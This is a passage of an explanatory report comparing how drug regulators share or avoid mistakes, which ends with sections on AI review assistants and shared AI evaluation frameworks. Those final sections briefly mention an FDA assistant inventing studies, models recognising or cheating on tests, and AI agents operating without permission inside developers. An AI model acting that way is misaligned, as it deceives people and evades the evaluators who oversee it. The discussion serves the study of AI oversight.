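The evidence is too weak to show that the EMA was right and the FDA wrong. *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer* notes that the excess of cancers wasn't statistically significant. With 6,000 people in each group, a harmless drug would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 17 per cent of the time. The cancers that stood out in patients, those of the pancreas, bowel and lung, also differed from the tumours of the breast, brain, skin and nerves that had worried the European reviewers. The rat study may have been a true warning that lorcaserin promotes cancer in general, or the later result may have been partly a coincidence.

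Both agencies knew about the tumours before they decided, so their disagreement was one of judgement. The FDA had first reacted much as the EMA later did, and changed its position after the new reading of the slides. Its approval also led to a larger trial, and the evidence from that trial led to the drug's withdrawal. The original trials had enrolled more than 7,500 people, far more than E1 asks for, but they were too short to reveal a cancer risk that built up over years. If every regulator had refused lorcaserin in 2013, probably nobody would have run the larger trial, and the question of cancer risk would still be open.

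### Aducanumab and lecanemab

Many people with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, and the company tested it in two identical trials with about 1,640 patients each. In March 2019 it stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. It then analysed a larger dataset and announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo. In the other trial, the high dose had no benefit.

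In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the successful trial could count as primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statisticians also had serious doubts. The agency still gave the drug accelerated approval on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds: it treated the removal of amyloid as a surrogate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Other regulators had the same two trials and didn't approve the drug. In December 2021 Japan's advisers asked for more data, and the EMA's committee recommended refusal, partly because nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022, before the re-examination had finished. It also withdrew its Canadian application that year, one of the 13 Canadian withdrawals that Lexchin counted.

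In January 2024 Biogen announced that, for commercial reasons, it would stop selling aducanumab and end its confirmatory trial. That trial would have shown whether the FDA or the other agencies had judged the drug correctly, so that question remains unsettled. But the case shows that an agency can disagree sharply with its own experts over a single dossier, and that several other agencies can decline to follow even the largest regulator.

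Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, also removes amyloid, but the evidence for it was better. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease, those on the drug declined 27 per cent more slowly over 18 months. The absolute difference was small, at 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and many doctors doubt that families would notice it. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6 per cent of patients on the drug, compared with 1.7 per cent on placebo. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but the swelling is occasionally severe or fatal. The risk is greatest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, roughly one patient in six.

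The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023, with a prominent warning about patients with two copies of ApoE4 but no ban on treating them. In July 2024 the EMA's committee recommended refusal because it thought the benefit too small to justify the risk. Britain's MHRA approved the drug in August 2024, but only for people with one copy of ApoE4 or none. After a re-examination, the EMA's committee recommended approval for the same group in November. In that group, 8.9 per cent of patients on the drug had brain swelling. The European Commission then asked the committee to review new safety information, and did not authorise the drug until April 2025.

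European patients who qualified therefore waited about nine months after the first opinion, and some of them will have become too ill to start treatment. Britain's decision suggests that the EMA could have identified the narrower use the first time. But the European review also kept the drug from the patients it was most likely to injure. Weighing the delay against that protection depends on how much a 0.45-point difference matters to a patient, which the trial can't settle. If the EMA misjudged the drug, it was too cautious, and patients harmed by excess caution are hard to count because they simply get worse without the drug.

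### Hindsight and the choice of cases

These cases can show how regulators come to share or avoid a mistake, but not how often either happens, because people remember them for the drug's failure or for a split between regulators that makes a good story. Lau and Seifert counted 347 drugs that both the FDA and the EMA approved, and olaratumab is only one of them.

Suppose 40 drugs approved by one agency turn out to be ineffective or dangerous, and a second agency had also approved 36 of them. The second agency avoided four of the first agency's mistakes, or 10 per cent. A writer who describes two of the shared failures and three of the four that the second agency avoided will leave readers thinking that it avoided 60 per cent.

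The FDA has sometimes been more careful than European regulators, although the divided decisions described here make Europe look like the more careful regulator. The EU approved the weight-loss drug rimonabant in 2006. The FDA's advisers unanimously rejected it a year later because of psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts, and in 2008 the EMA recommended suspending it for much the same reason. The FDA and national authorities in Europe all approved the painkiller Vioxx, and many regulators missed its heart risk.

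Hindsight also affects how we judge CENTAUR. Its weaknesses look obvious now that PHOENIX has failed, but criticizing them would seem pedantic if PHOENIX had succeeded. Under the assumptions used earlier, 63 of every 100 drugs with one successful trial work. A regulator that approved all 100 would be wrong about 37, and each of those 37 approvals would later look careless.

Some errors never come to light. A useless drug can stay on sale for decades if nobody runs another trial, and detecting a small increase in a common cancer takes thousands of patients. Wrong refusals are even harder to detect, because sponsors rarely pay for another trial once every agency has turned a drug down. Lecanemab is unusual because the agency that refused it reversed its decision within four months. Published cases therefore make refusal look more valuable than it is, and they omit failures that no regulator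 has yet noticed.

### Withdrawals across countries

Systematic studies avoid some of these problems by trying to count every withdrawal. The largest is Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). They searched WHO records, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals for drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013.

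| Where the product left the market | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 43 | 9% |
| Two or more countries, but not worldwide | 240 | 52% |
| One country only | 179 | 39% |

Regulators rarely all withdraw the same drug, but this alone doesn't show that they make careful, separate judgements. A country can't withdraw a drug it never approved, and the table doesn't show where each drug was on sale. Some of the 179 may have been sold in only one country. Others may have stayed on sale elsewhere because a regulator had weak monitoring or never heard about the problem. Onakpoya and colleagues found significantly fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than on other continents, and they cite a WHO finding that 39 per cent of African nations lacked adequate regulatory capacity.

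Most decisions also rested on thin evidence. In 71 per cent of cases the best available evidence was reports about individual patients, although this fell to 35 per cent for drugs launched from 2000 onwards. Two regulators could easily interpret a few such reports differently. The median gap between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, but three for drugs launched after 1960.

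The review would have missed most of the cases described above. It excluded contamination, which rules out valsartan, and it counted only drugs withdrawn for causing harm, which rules out olaratumab and AMX0035. Lorcaserin would have qualified, but it left the market too late to be included.

*US postmarketed drug removals* compared drugs removed from the American market with those on sale in Europe. It found 25 still available in at least one EU country, including 15 that the FDA had withdrawn. Another 130 didn't appear in any of the European databases, either because they had never been approved there or had since lost approval. The databases don't show whether European regulators once approved one of these drugs by mistake or never reviewed it.

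Regulators sometimes have defensible reasons to make different decisions about a drug after approving it. *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals* examined seven cancer drugs, including bevacizumab (Avastin), that one region had withdrawn for a particular use while another still allowed it. The study judged most of the decisions acceptable, since they depended on which endpoint an agency valued and how much risk it would tolerate. But it also found that Japan's ordinary approval system had no withdrawal procedure that worked in practice. Japanese regulators prefer to strengthen warnings or narrow a drug's use, so a drug's continued approval in Japan may be a poor guide to what they think of the evidence.

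Regulators don't always act on news of a withdrawal either. Canada asks sponsors of conditionally approved drugs to report significant foreign decisions within 15 days. But *Conditional Drug Approval as a Path to Market for Oncology Drugs* describes three uses of cancer drugs that lost approval in the United States but kept it in Canada, with no public response from Health Canada. In poorer countries the delay can be much longer. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* found 11 medicines that had left the market worldwide but remained on at least one national list of essential drugs. It proposes a single public website where each country would record its withdrawals and the reasons for them.

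## What regulators can learn beyond the sponsor's dossier

Regulators that receive the same dossier can still look for information the sponsor didn't select or summarise. Their statisticians can rerun an analysis from individual patients' records, and their inspectors can compare those records with the files at the trial site. Outside researchers sometimes find problems that agencies missed. After approval, doctors' reports and national health records show what happens to people the sponsor never enrolled. Each source can expose errors that rereading the dossier would not, but only if its information is separate from the sponsor's account and from what other agencies already have.

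### Reanalysing individual patients' records

Unlike the FDA and the PMDA, the EMA has normally reviewed drugs without electronic datasets of individual patients. Sponsors send it grouped results in clinical summaries, or individual records as PDF listings. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* says this can hinder analysis and slow the review. Statisticians can't easily run new calculations on a PDF listing. European law already allows reviewers to ask for usable data, but they have not done so routinely.

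Suppose 40 patients drop out of a trial and the sponsor assumes that their condition stayed the same. A reviewer with only the summary can question the assumption and ask the sponsor for another calculation, but a reviewer with the data can count all 40 as failures and see within an hour whether the drug still appears to work. With the data, the reviewer can also try several assumptions without telling the sponsor which ones look worrying.

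The standard data packages have two layers, SDTM and ADaM. SDTM holds the observations roughly as the trial staff collected them. ADaM holds datasets that the sponsor has prepared for analysis, which reflect its decisions about whom to count, how to fill gaps and when a patient's disease got worse. A reviewer who starts from ADaM can check the sponsor's arithmetic and try other statistical methods, but still relies on many of those decisions. Starting from SDTM takes longer but lets the reviewer change them. Neither layer includes events that the trial doctor never recorded.

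The diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) shows how much can depend on these records. In 2010 an FDA medical reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through several hundred patients' case report forms from a large trial of the drug's effect on the heart. He told the agency's advisers that the sponsor had handled many cases in ways that favoured the drug. That September the FDA restricted the drug's use and required an independent group to reclassify the trial's events. Its results were close to the sponsor's, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Marciniak had raised a serious question that nobody could have raised from the summary, but the reanalysis didn't settle it.

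Sponsors in the EMA's pilot with patient-level data volunteered their datasets, and national assessment teams or a contractor analysed them. The EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83 per cent saw at least one benefit for the review, such as a better understanding of the dossier or fewer questions to the sponsor, and 93 per cent saw a benefit for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants thought statistical reanalysis was most useful for complex dossiers and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks.

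These are participants' opinions, and they don't show that the data changed any decision. The sample was also favourable, since a company with an awkward dataset had little reason to volunteer. A stronger test would give one team the summary and another the full data for the same drug, then compare the conclusions they reached before meeting.

In the pilot, national agencies outside the lead assessment teams ran their own analyses and used them in their comments on the applications. This bears directly on independence, because it shows that several groups within the European system can test the same data in different ways. But participants reported uneven expertise, with shortages in statistical programming and in modelling how the body handles a drug. A small agency without those skills gains little from receiving the files.

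By December 2025 the pilot had included 13 applications, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) called it successful. The network of European regulators then decided to make the practice permanent. Under its work plan, EMA's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), the network will move to systematic submission of patient-level data for centrally authorised medicines between 2026 and 2028. A follow-up report on the pilot is due in the second quarter of 2027.

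The change accompanies the EU's new pharmaceutical law. The Commission originally proposed that sponsors submit these data when they first apply. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026 and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines.

Once European reviewers receive individual patient data, they will be able to reanalyse trials as their American and Japanese colleagues do, often with the same files. The EMA pilot generally accepted data packages that sponsors had prepared for other regulators, as Psarelli explains in *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials*. This saves sponsors work, but a mistake in preparing a package reaches every agency that uses it. Reanalysis gives reviewers more ways to disagree with the sponsor about a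 trial, but they still rely on what the sponsor recorded.

### GVK Biosciences and the value of inspections

An inspector can check whether the recorded events happened. In May 2014 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited a site in Hyderabad run by GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that conducted studies for drug manufacturers. Many of these studies supported generic medicines. In such a study, volunteers take the generic and the original drug at different times, and researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. If the levels match closely enough, regulators accept the generic without new trials in patients.

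The inspectors found that GVK staff had falsified electrocardiograms, the heart recordings that doctors used to check on the volunteers. NovaMedica (2015) reported that they came from nine studies between 2008 and 2014. Other measurements showed whether a generic matched the original, but if staff had falsified one kind of record for years, regulators had little reason to trust the site's other records.

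The Pharmaceutical Journal's *France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg suspend drug licences* reports that the four countries suspended 25 generics as a precaution before the EMA had finished its review. The EMA's committee then reviewed about 1,000 products, counting each form and strength separately. In January 2015 it recommended suspending those that depended on the Hyderabad studies, unless a country considered a medicine critical for its patients. Companies had 12 months to supply new data for critical medicines.

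Companies asked the committee to re-examine seven of the medicines, but Ward reports that it confirmed the suspensions. After the re-examination, EMA's *GVK Biosciences* put the number recommended for suspension at around 700. Another 300 or so stayed on the market because their manufacturers had enough evidence from other sources. The committee found no sign that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

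Rereading the dossiers would probably not have exposed the falsification. A falsified heart recording looks like a genuine one in a table of normal results, so the error was in the evidence that reviewers worked from. One country's inspectors corrected it for the whole EU. The 300 products that stayed on the market also show the value of separate evidence, because their manufacturers didn't depend on a single site.

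Inspections are expensive, so agencies have good reason to share them. But sharing can mean either spreading inspectors across more sites or sending fewer inspectors. Suppose one of 100 trial sites has falsified its records, and each of five agencies can inspect ten sites.

| How the agencies organise their inspections | Chance that someone visits the bad site |
|---|---|
| Each chooses ten sites at random | 41% |
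| They divide the list and visit 50 different sites | 50% |
| One visits ten sites and the others rely on its reports | 10% |

The second of the three arrangements is the best, and the third is the cheapest. Both avoid duplicate visits, so a fall in duplication could mean the agencies have adopted either one.

Regulators have had a formal programme for inspecting makers of active ingredients since 2011, after a two-year pilot. *Cooperation of international authorities for inspecting API manufacturers* describes its aims as more efficient inspections and less unnecessary repetition. The early participants included the FDA, the PMDA, Health Canada, the TGA, WHO and several European authorities. Participants exchange information about factories and sometimes inspect one together. In 2026 the EMA reported that joint inspections had halved. Regulators may have learned less as a result, since two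 teams at one factory may notice different things, but they may have learned more if each team went to a factory that nobody would otherwise have visited.

The drug industry's European association, EFPIA, found in its survey of inspections in 2025 that visits by foreign authorities were decreasing. It took this as a sign that regulators were relying more on one another, and it called for them to do so further. Its members have an interest in fewer inspections, and the number of visits to their factories can't show whether agencies used the time saved to look elsewhere.

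If agencies all use the same risk factors to choose inspection sites, they will tend to visit the same places and miss the same ones. EMA's *KEY FIGURES IN 2025* describes a programme of clinical trial inspections that combines risk factors with a random element. Random selection gives inspectors some chance of finding misconduct at a site they would not have chosen based on risk scores.

### The dispute over Tamiflu

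Outside researchers can spend years on a question that an agency has closed, though they cannot inspect sites. The best-known example concerns oseltamivir (Tamiflu), Roche's flu drug. The United States approved it in 1999 and the EU in 2002. Governments later stockpiled it for a pandemic, and Britain alone spent about £424 million. They hoped it would prevent pneumonia and hospital admissions as well as shorten the illness.

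Much of that hope came from a 2003 analysis that combined ten trials funded by Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in medical journals. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the analysis in its review of flu drugs. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers hadn't seen most of the trials in the analysis.

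The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the clinical study reports, which are far more detailed than journal articles. In 2011 the EMA released the reports it had, but many were missing sections because the agency had never obtained the complete versions. The FDA had fuller reports and patient-level data. Roche handed over the complete reports in 2013, more than four years after the request.

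The reports included trials never published in journals, among them the largest trial of oseltamivir as a treatment, with more than 1,400 adults. They also described how trial doctors had diagnosed complications. In their 2014 review, Jefferson and colleagues found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the trials that used a detailed form to diagnose it showed no clear effect. The drug caused nausea in about one adult in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22.

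The FDA had been sceptical from early on. Its label stated that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of flu, while the European product information described a reduction in chest complications that needed antibiotics. The FDA had the more complete evidence and approved the more cautious wording. This fits the idea that fuller data lead to better judgement, but one drug can't prove it, and the FDA may simply have set a stricter standard for such claims.

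Full access didn't end the argument either. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published another analysis of patient-level data from Roche's trials in adults. Their funding came originally from Roche. They concentrated on patients with confirmed flu and found fewer chest complications requiring antibiotics (4.9 per cent with the drug and 8.7 per cent without) and fewer hospital admissions (0.6 and 1.7 per cent). Restricting the analysis to these patients makes sense if oseltamivir works only against flu. Jefferson's team objected that the drug might affect the antibody tests used to confirm infection, which would make the two groups hard to compare. Doctors also can't always tell which patients have flu when they prescribe the drug.

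Two groups had therefore read largely the same trials and reached different conclusions on the question that mattered most to governments. Outsiders couldn't have had that argument before 2013, because the relevant evidence was in company and agency files. In 2016 the EMA began publishing the clinical reports that sponsors submit, under a policy that took effect in 2015, though it suspended most of this work for several years after 2018. Health Canada began doing the same in 2019. Outside experts can use these reports to catch a judgement error that several agencies share, but they usually do so after approval, and nobody has a duty to look for such errors.

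### Safety warnings in four countries

Once a drug is on sale, evidence about it starts to come from sources other than the sponsor's trials, and regulators disagree far more often. *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, 2019) compares the warnings that regulators in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States issued from 2007 to 2016. It covers 1,441 advisories about 680 drug risks, each a particular danger of a particular drug that at least one of the four regulators had warned about.

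Brennan (2019) reports in *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory* that Britain's MHRA issued warnings for 344 of the 657 risks (52.4 per cent) involving medicines approved there, and Health Canada for 317 of 635. The FDA issued warnings for 41 per cent and the TGA for fewer than 30 per cent. According to BCMJ's *Are Canadians in the dark about potential drug safety risks?*, the four regulators' decisions on whether to warn were consistent only 10 per cent of the time.

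The agencies agreed far less often on warnings than on approvals, where the FDA and the EMA eventually agreed on 98 per cent of applications. But the two percentages come from very different samples. Most applications are for drugs worth approving, while the study of warnings left out every risk for which none of the four agencies issued a warning. If the agencies had also considered 1,360 other suspected risks, twice the number in the study, and all decided against a warning for each, their agreement would have risen from 10 to 70 per cent.

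The agencies' warnings were partly related. If each agency had issued warnings independently at the rates above, all four would have warned about roughly 3 per cent of the risks. The actual figure was about three times as high. Regulators respond to the same dangers and to one another's news, but each still has considerable discretion.

Most of that room seems to be for judgement. The Medical Republic's *Is the TGA failing to report drug risks?* reports that Barbara Mintzes, who led the research, noted that agreement was low even though the regulators relied on the same information. One agency may think a few cases of liver injury justify a public warning, while another waits for more cases or quietly changes the label. The study counted advisories, so it can't show whether the second agency was careless or had chosen another response, or which warnings were right. The MHRA may have caught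 more real dangers than the others, or raised more false alarms.

A missing warning may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues studied how prescribing changed after warnings in Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States. The changes varied widely and were modest on average. Some doctors may never hear a warning, and others may hear it but decide that the drug is still the best choice.

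After approval, regulators differ in more than the individual warnings they issue. *Pharmacovigilance in Europe and North America* (2012), by Mary Wiktorowicz, Joel Lexchin and Kathy Moscou, describes divergent approaches to monitoring drugs on sale, whereas ICH had written common rules for testing them before sale. This divergence puts patients at a disadvantage in countries that warn late, but it benefits regulators as a group because a warning from the British regulator gives the Australian one a reason to look at its own cases.

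### Health records and common rules for using them

The reports behind many drug warnings overlap across countries. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects locally, to their national agency. But companies must also pass on serious cases they learn about, often to several regulators. A case of liver failure in Lyon may therefore appear in databases in Europe, the United States and Japan. An analyst who finds the same pattern in all three may be looking at some of the same patients.

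Such reports are also hard to interpret, because many doctors never report side effects and a regulator usually doesn't know exactly how many people have taken the drug. Twenty reports of heart attacks could mean that the drug has a serious problem, or just that many older people take it.

Health records can supply the missing numbers. In the EU, regulators can use the DARWIN EU network to commission studies of records from hospitals, family doctors, insurers and disease registries. By early 2026 the network had 40 data partners in 18 countries, covering more than 250 million patients, according to EMA. This evidence is more independent of the sponsor than anything in the dossier, because the regulator chooses the question and the sponsor neither selects the patients nor writes the analysis. A typical study now takes about four months from the approved plan to the results.

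Patient records can cover enough people to reveal rare harms that trials would probably miss. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 will usually be missing from a dossier that covers 1,500 people. If 100,000 people in the records take the drug, about 20 of them will be affected, enough to stand out if the harm is otherwise very rare.

Health records are harder to interpret than randomized trials because doctors choose who gets each drug. They may give a new drug mainly to people for whom older ones have failed, and those people may do badly whatever they take. Records from several countries help because prescribing habits differ. If the same harm appears both where doctors give the drug early and where they use it only as a last resort, the patients' earlier illness is a less likely explanation.

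Staggered approval also gives later regulators more evidence. A regulator that reviews a drug two years after the FDA approved it can examine what has happened to American patients since. This is hardly a reason to delay on purpose, because the earlier patients bear the risk and patients in the later country wait longer for a drug that may help them.

It is less clear how often health records change a decision. In a survey of people who had requested European studies, 30 per cent reported using the results directly in a formal regulatory decision. Others valued the studies for preparation or for learning about methods. Before a drug is on sale, the records can show how common a disease is and how patients usually fare, but not what the new drug does.

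ICH is now standardising these later sources too. In 2025 it adopted E2D(R1), a revised guideline on reporting side effects after approval, which sets out which cases companies must report and how to handle newer sources, such as social media and companies' patient support programmes. Common definitions make it easier to combine reports from different countries. But if they leave out an important kind of case, those cases will be missing from every country's database.

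A second guideline from 2025, M14, sets out how to plan, design and analyse drug safety studies that use health records. Under M14, researchers should consider whether the records suit the question, write a protocol and deal with likely sources of bias. Sharing a method in these studies threatens independence less than sharing a dossier does before approval. Danish hospital records and Canadian insurance claims cover different patients and are compiled by different people for different purposes. If both research teams follow M14, they may make the same mistake in method, but a fault in the Danish records won't affect the Canadian ones.

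M14 could even improve the independent checks. When two studies define stroke differently and disagree, nobody can tell whether the drug or the definition caused the disagreement. The benefit would disappear if agencies decided that one study done to the common standard was enough for everyone.

### AI tools for writing and reading dossiers

Drug companies have started using language models to draft parts of the dossier. Novo Nordisk, for example, has used Anthropic's Claude to write first drafts of clinical study reports, which its staff then check. Regulators are using similar tools to read what companies send. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant for its employees that can summarise reports of side effects, compare labels and help choose inspection targets. The following month CNN reported that some employees had seen it invent studies. The FDA said staff weren't required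 to use it.

European regulators are planning their AI tools together. By the end of 2025 they had collected 61 possible uses for AI in drafting and summarising, checking quality, and finding information in existing documents. They have adopted a framework for sharing tools among national agencies, and in April 2026 they were preparing a pilot "prompt community", according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). Sharing will help small agencies most, since few could build such tools alone. The EMA and the FDA have also worked closely on ten principles for using AI to produce evidence about medicines.

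A good assistant could make reviews more independent of the sponsor. It could help a small team search thousands of pages of study reports that the team would otherwise know only from the sponsor's summary. It could also write the code for a reanalysis, which would ease the shortage of programmers that the EMA's pilot revealed. Reviewers might then have time to question more of the sponsor's choices.

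Agencies using the same model could miss the same things. Suppose three agencies review bad drugs with sound evidence. Without AI, each approves 10 per cent of them by mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated. An AI assistant cuts each agency's ordinary error rate to 5 per cent. But for 3 per cent of the drugs, its summary omits the most important warning sign, and every reviewer who relies on the summary approves the drug.

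| | One agency approves a bad drug | All three approve it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 0.1% |
| All three use the same assistant | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| Each uses an assistant with unrelated omissions | 7.9% | 0.05% |

Each agency makes fewer mistakes with the assistant, so each has a good reason to adopt it. But when all three use the same one, a bad drug is about 30 times as likely to get past them all. These numbers are invented. The problem shrinks if reviewers check the underlying data, and it would be worse if the sponsor had used the same model to write the report, because a model may be less likely to flag problems in an explanation it would have produced itself. Press reports in 2025 described Elsa as built on Claude, so a company and its regulator could already have been using related models.

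Models from different suppliers might still make related omissions. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the answers of hundreds of models to standard test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Multiple-choice questions are very different from a drug review, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But companies train their models on much of the same text, which could produce shared faults like those of Knight and Leveson's programmers.

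Regulators could measure the risk in their own work using dossiers they already hold for drugs that later failed, such as lorcaserin or the contaminated valsartan. They could remove anything that reveals the outcome and ask each agency's assistant to list the main concerns. Models may have learned about famous failures in training, so less familiar cases or dossiers with deliberately planted errors would make a fairer test. The agencies would need to compare which problems each assistant missed, because two assistants that each find 90 per cent of the problems could miss the same ones or entirely different ones.

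## Whether shared AI evaluation frameworks carry the same risk

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. Government institutes and independent groups also run their own tests. AI has no equivalent of ICH or the CTD, and most countries let a developer release a model without anyone's approval. But governments have begun to agree on parts of an evaluation framework, a set of tests, methods and reporting rules for judging a model's capabilities and risks. If they all judge a model by the same tests, or by its developer's account of it, they may all make the same mistake, as drug regulators did with olaratumab.

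### How AI evaluation is converging

The nearest counterpart to ICH is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are all public authorities, whereas drug companies helped to found ICH.

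The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started with joint tests. In the first, in 2024, it ran one model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and members discussed how differences in method affected the results. Both platforms send questions to a model, handle errors and record the answers, so an institute doesn't have to write that code itself. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the next exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

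A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States belongs to the network but isn't on the published participant lists for the second and third exercises.

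In July 2026 the network published a guide for outside evaluators, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Under the guide, an evaluator should work roughly as follows:

1. Define the ability to be measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and the reason for measuring it.
2. Choose existing tests that fit, and check whether they are too easy and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
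3. Split the questions into a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the instructions and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run.
4. Score every model by the same criteria. If another AI model does the scoring, compare a sample of its marks with human ones.
5. Keep full records and read them for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

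The guide draws heavily on a US government document, NIST AI 800-2, and covers only tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and most of what is specific to testing agents. Governments have therefore made the most progress in standardising computer-marked tests, which are the easiest to standardise.

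The EU comes closest to a common dossier. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report describes the model, the risks the company considered, the tests it ran and its reasons for going ahead. According to the network's guide, the code also requires companies to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them.

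The United States has relied more on direct access to models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its Claude models for almost three weeks.

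On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These headings leave open whether governments would share tests, reports or only principles.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of the public evidence about a new model comes from the company that made it. The system card a developer publishes at release describes the model's test results and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues a case about overall danger, much as a sponsor does in the clinical overview of a drug dossier.

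Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably aren't concealing strong abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining catastrophic harm. It lists several limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly an independent check, since Anthropic develops Claude.

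Outside evaluators produce a different kind of evidence. METR, a Californian research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately and included its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, so readers could tell which facts came only from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release.

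But outside evaluators' results often reach the public through the developer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for two new models includes a section by METR on one of them, Mythos 5.2. If the same results also went into a report for the EU, an official who read both documents might think two evaluators had agreed when only one had run any tests. Reliance creates the same problem in drug review when several approvals rest on a single assessment.

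Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the public evidence is too limited for ordinary auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company covers all the important questions. She wants outsiders to investigate those questions themselves and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, and competing companies could copy the methods that worked.

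Some writers have looked to drug regulation for a stronger version of this. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended oversight modelled on the FDA's, in which developers carry the burden of proof and regulators have extensive access to information. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the technology industry, stressed in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's power to keep a product off the market makes companies produce evidence they otherwise wouldn't. Both reports focus on the powers a single regulator needs. Their proposals would improve the evidence but wouldn't by themselves make several countries' evaluations independent, because an AI regulator with the FDA's powers could still base its decision mostly on a company's own file.

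### The case for common tests

Without common methods, two companies' results can be impossible to compare. Suppose each attempt a model makes at a hacking problem has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. An evaluator that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30 per cent, while one that allows five will report 83 per cent. The wording of the question, the amount of computation and the service that runs the model can also change the result. A government deciding which of two models is more dangerous needs to know that a difference in results comes from the models.

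Comparability also matters over time, because developers release new versions of a model every few months. An institute can detect a sudden increase in ability only if it measures each version in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied this logic across companies, assessing the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Four evaluators using their own definitions could have produced reports that readers could not compare.

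Good tests also need specialists. A realistic test of whether a model could help with a biological weapon requires people who know which steps are difficult and which details are too dangerous to publish, and few countries have many of them. With shared software, a small institute can concentrate on problems it knows better than anyone else, such as how safeguards perform in Kiswahili. Established software also contains fewer mistakes than code written in a hurry by each institute. UK AISI published more of its own tools in June 2026, according to its notice.

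Developers also have a reasonable complaint about conflicting demands. If ten countries each wanted 30 days with a model and insisted on taking turns, a release would wait ten months, by which time the company would probably have a better model. The countries could test at the same time, but the company would still have to support ten sets of tools and answer ten sets of questions, and its safety staff might spend their time on paperwork instead of on the model.

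The strongest argument for shared standards is that a company that adopts a costly precaution may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Cotra thinks reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and across borders. If national rules differed widely, developers would have a reason to move to the most lenient country, as a drug sponsor might choose the most lenient regulator.

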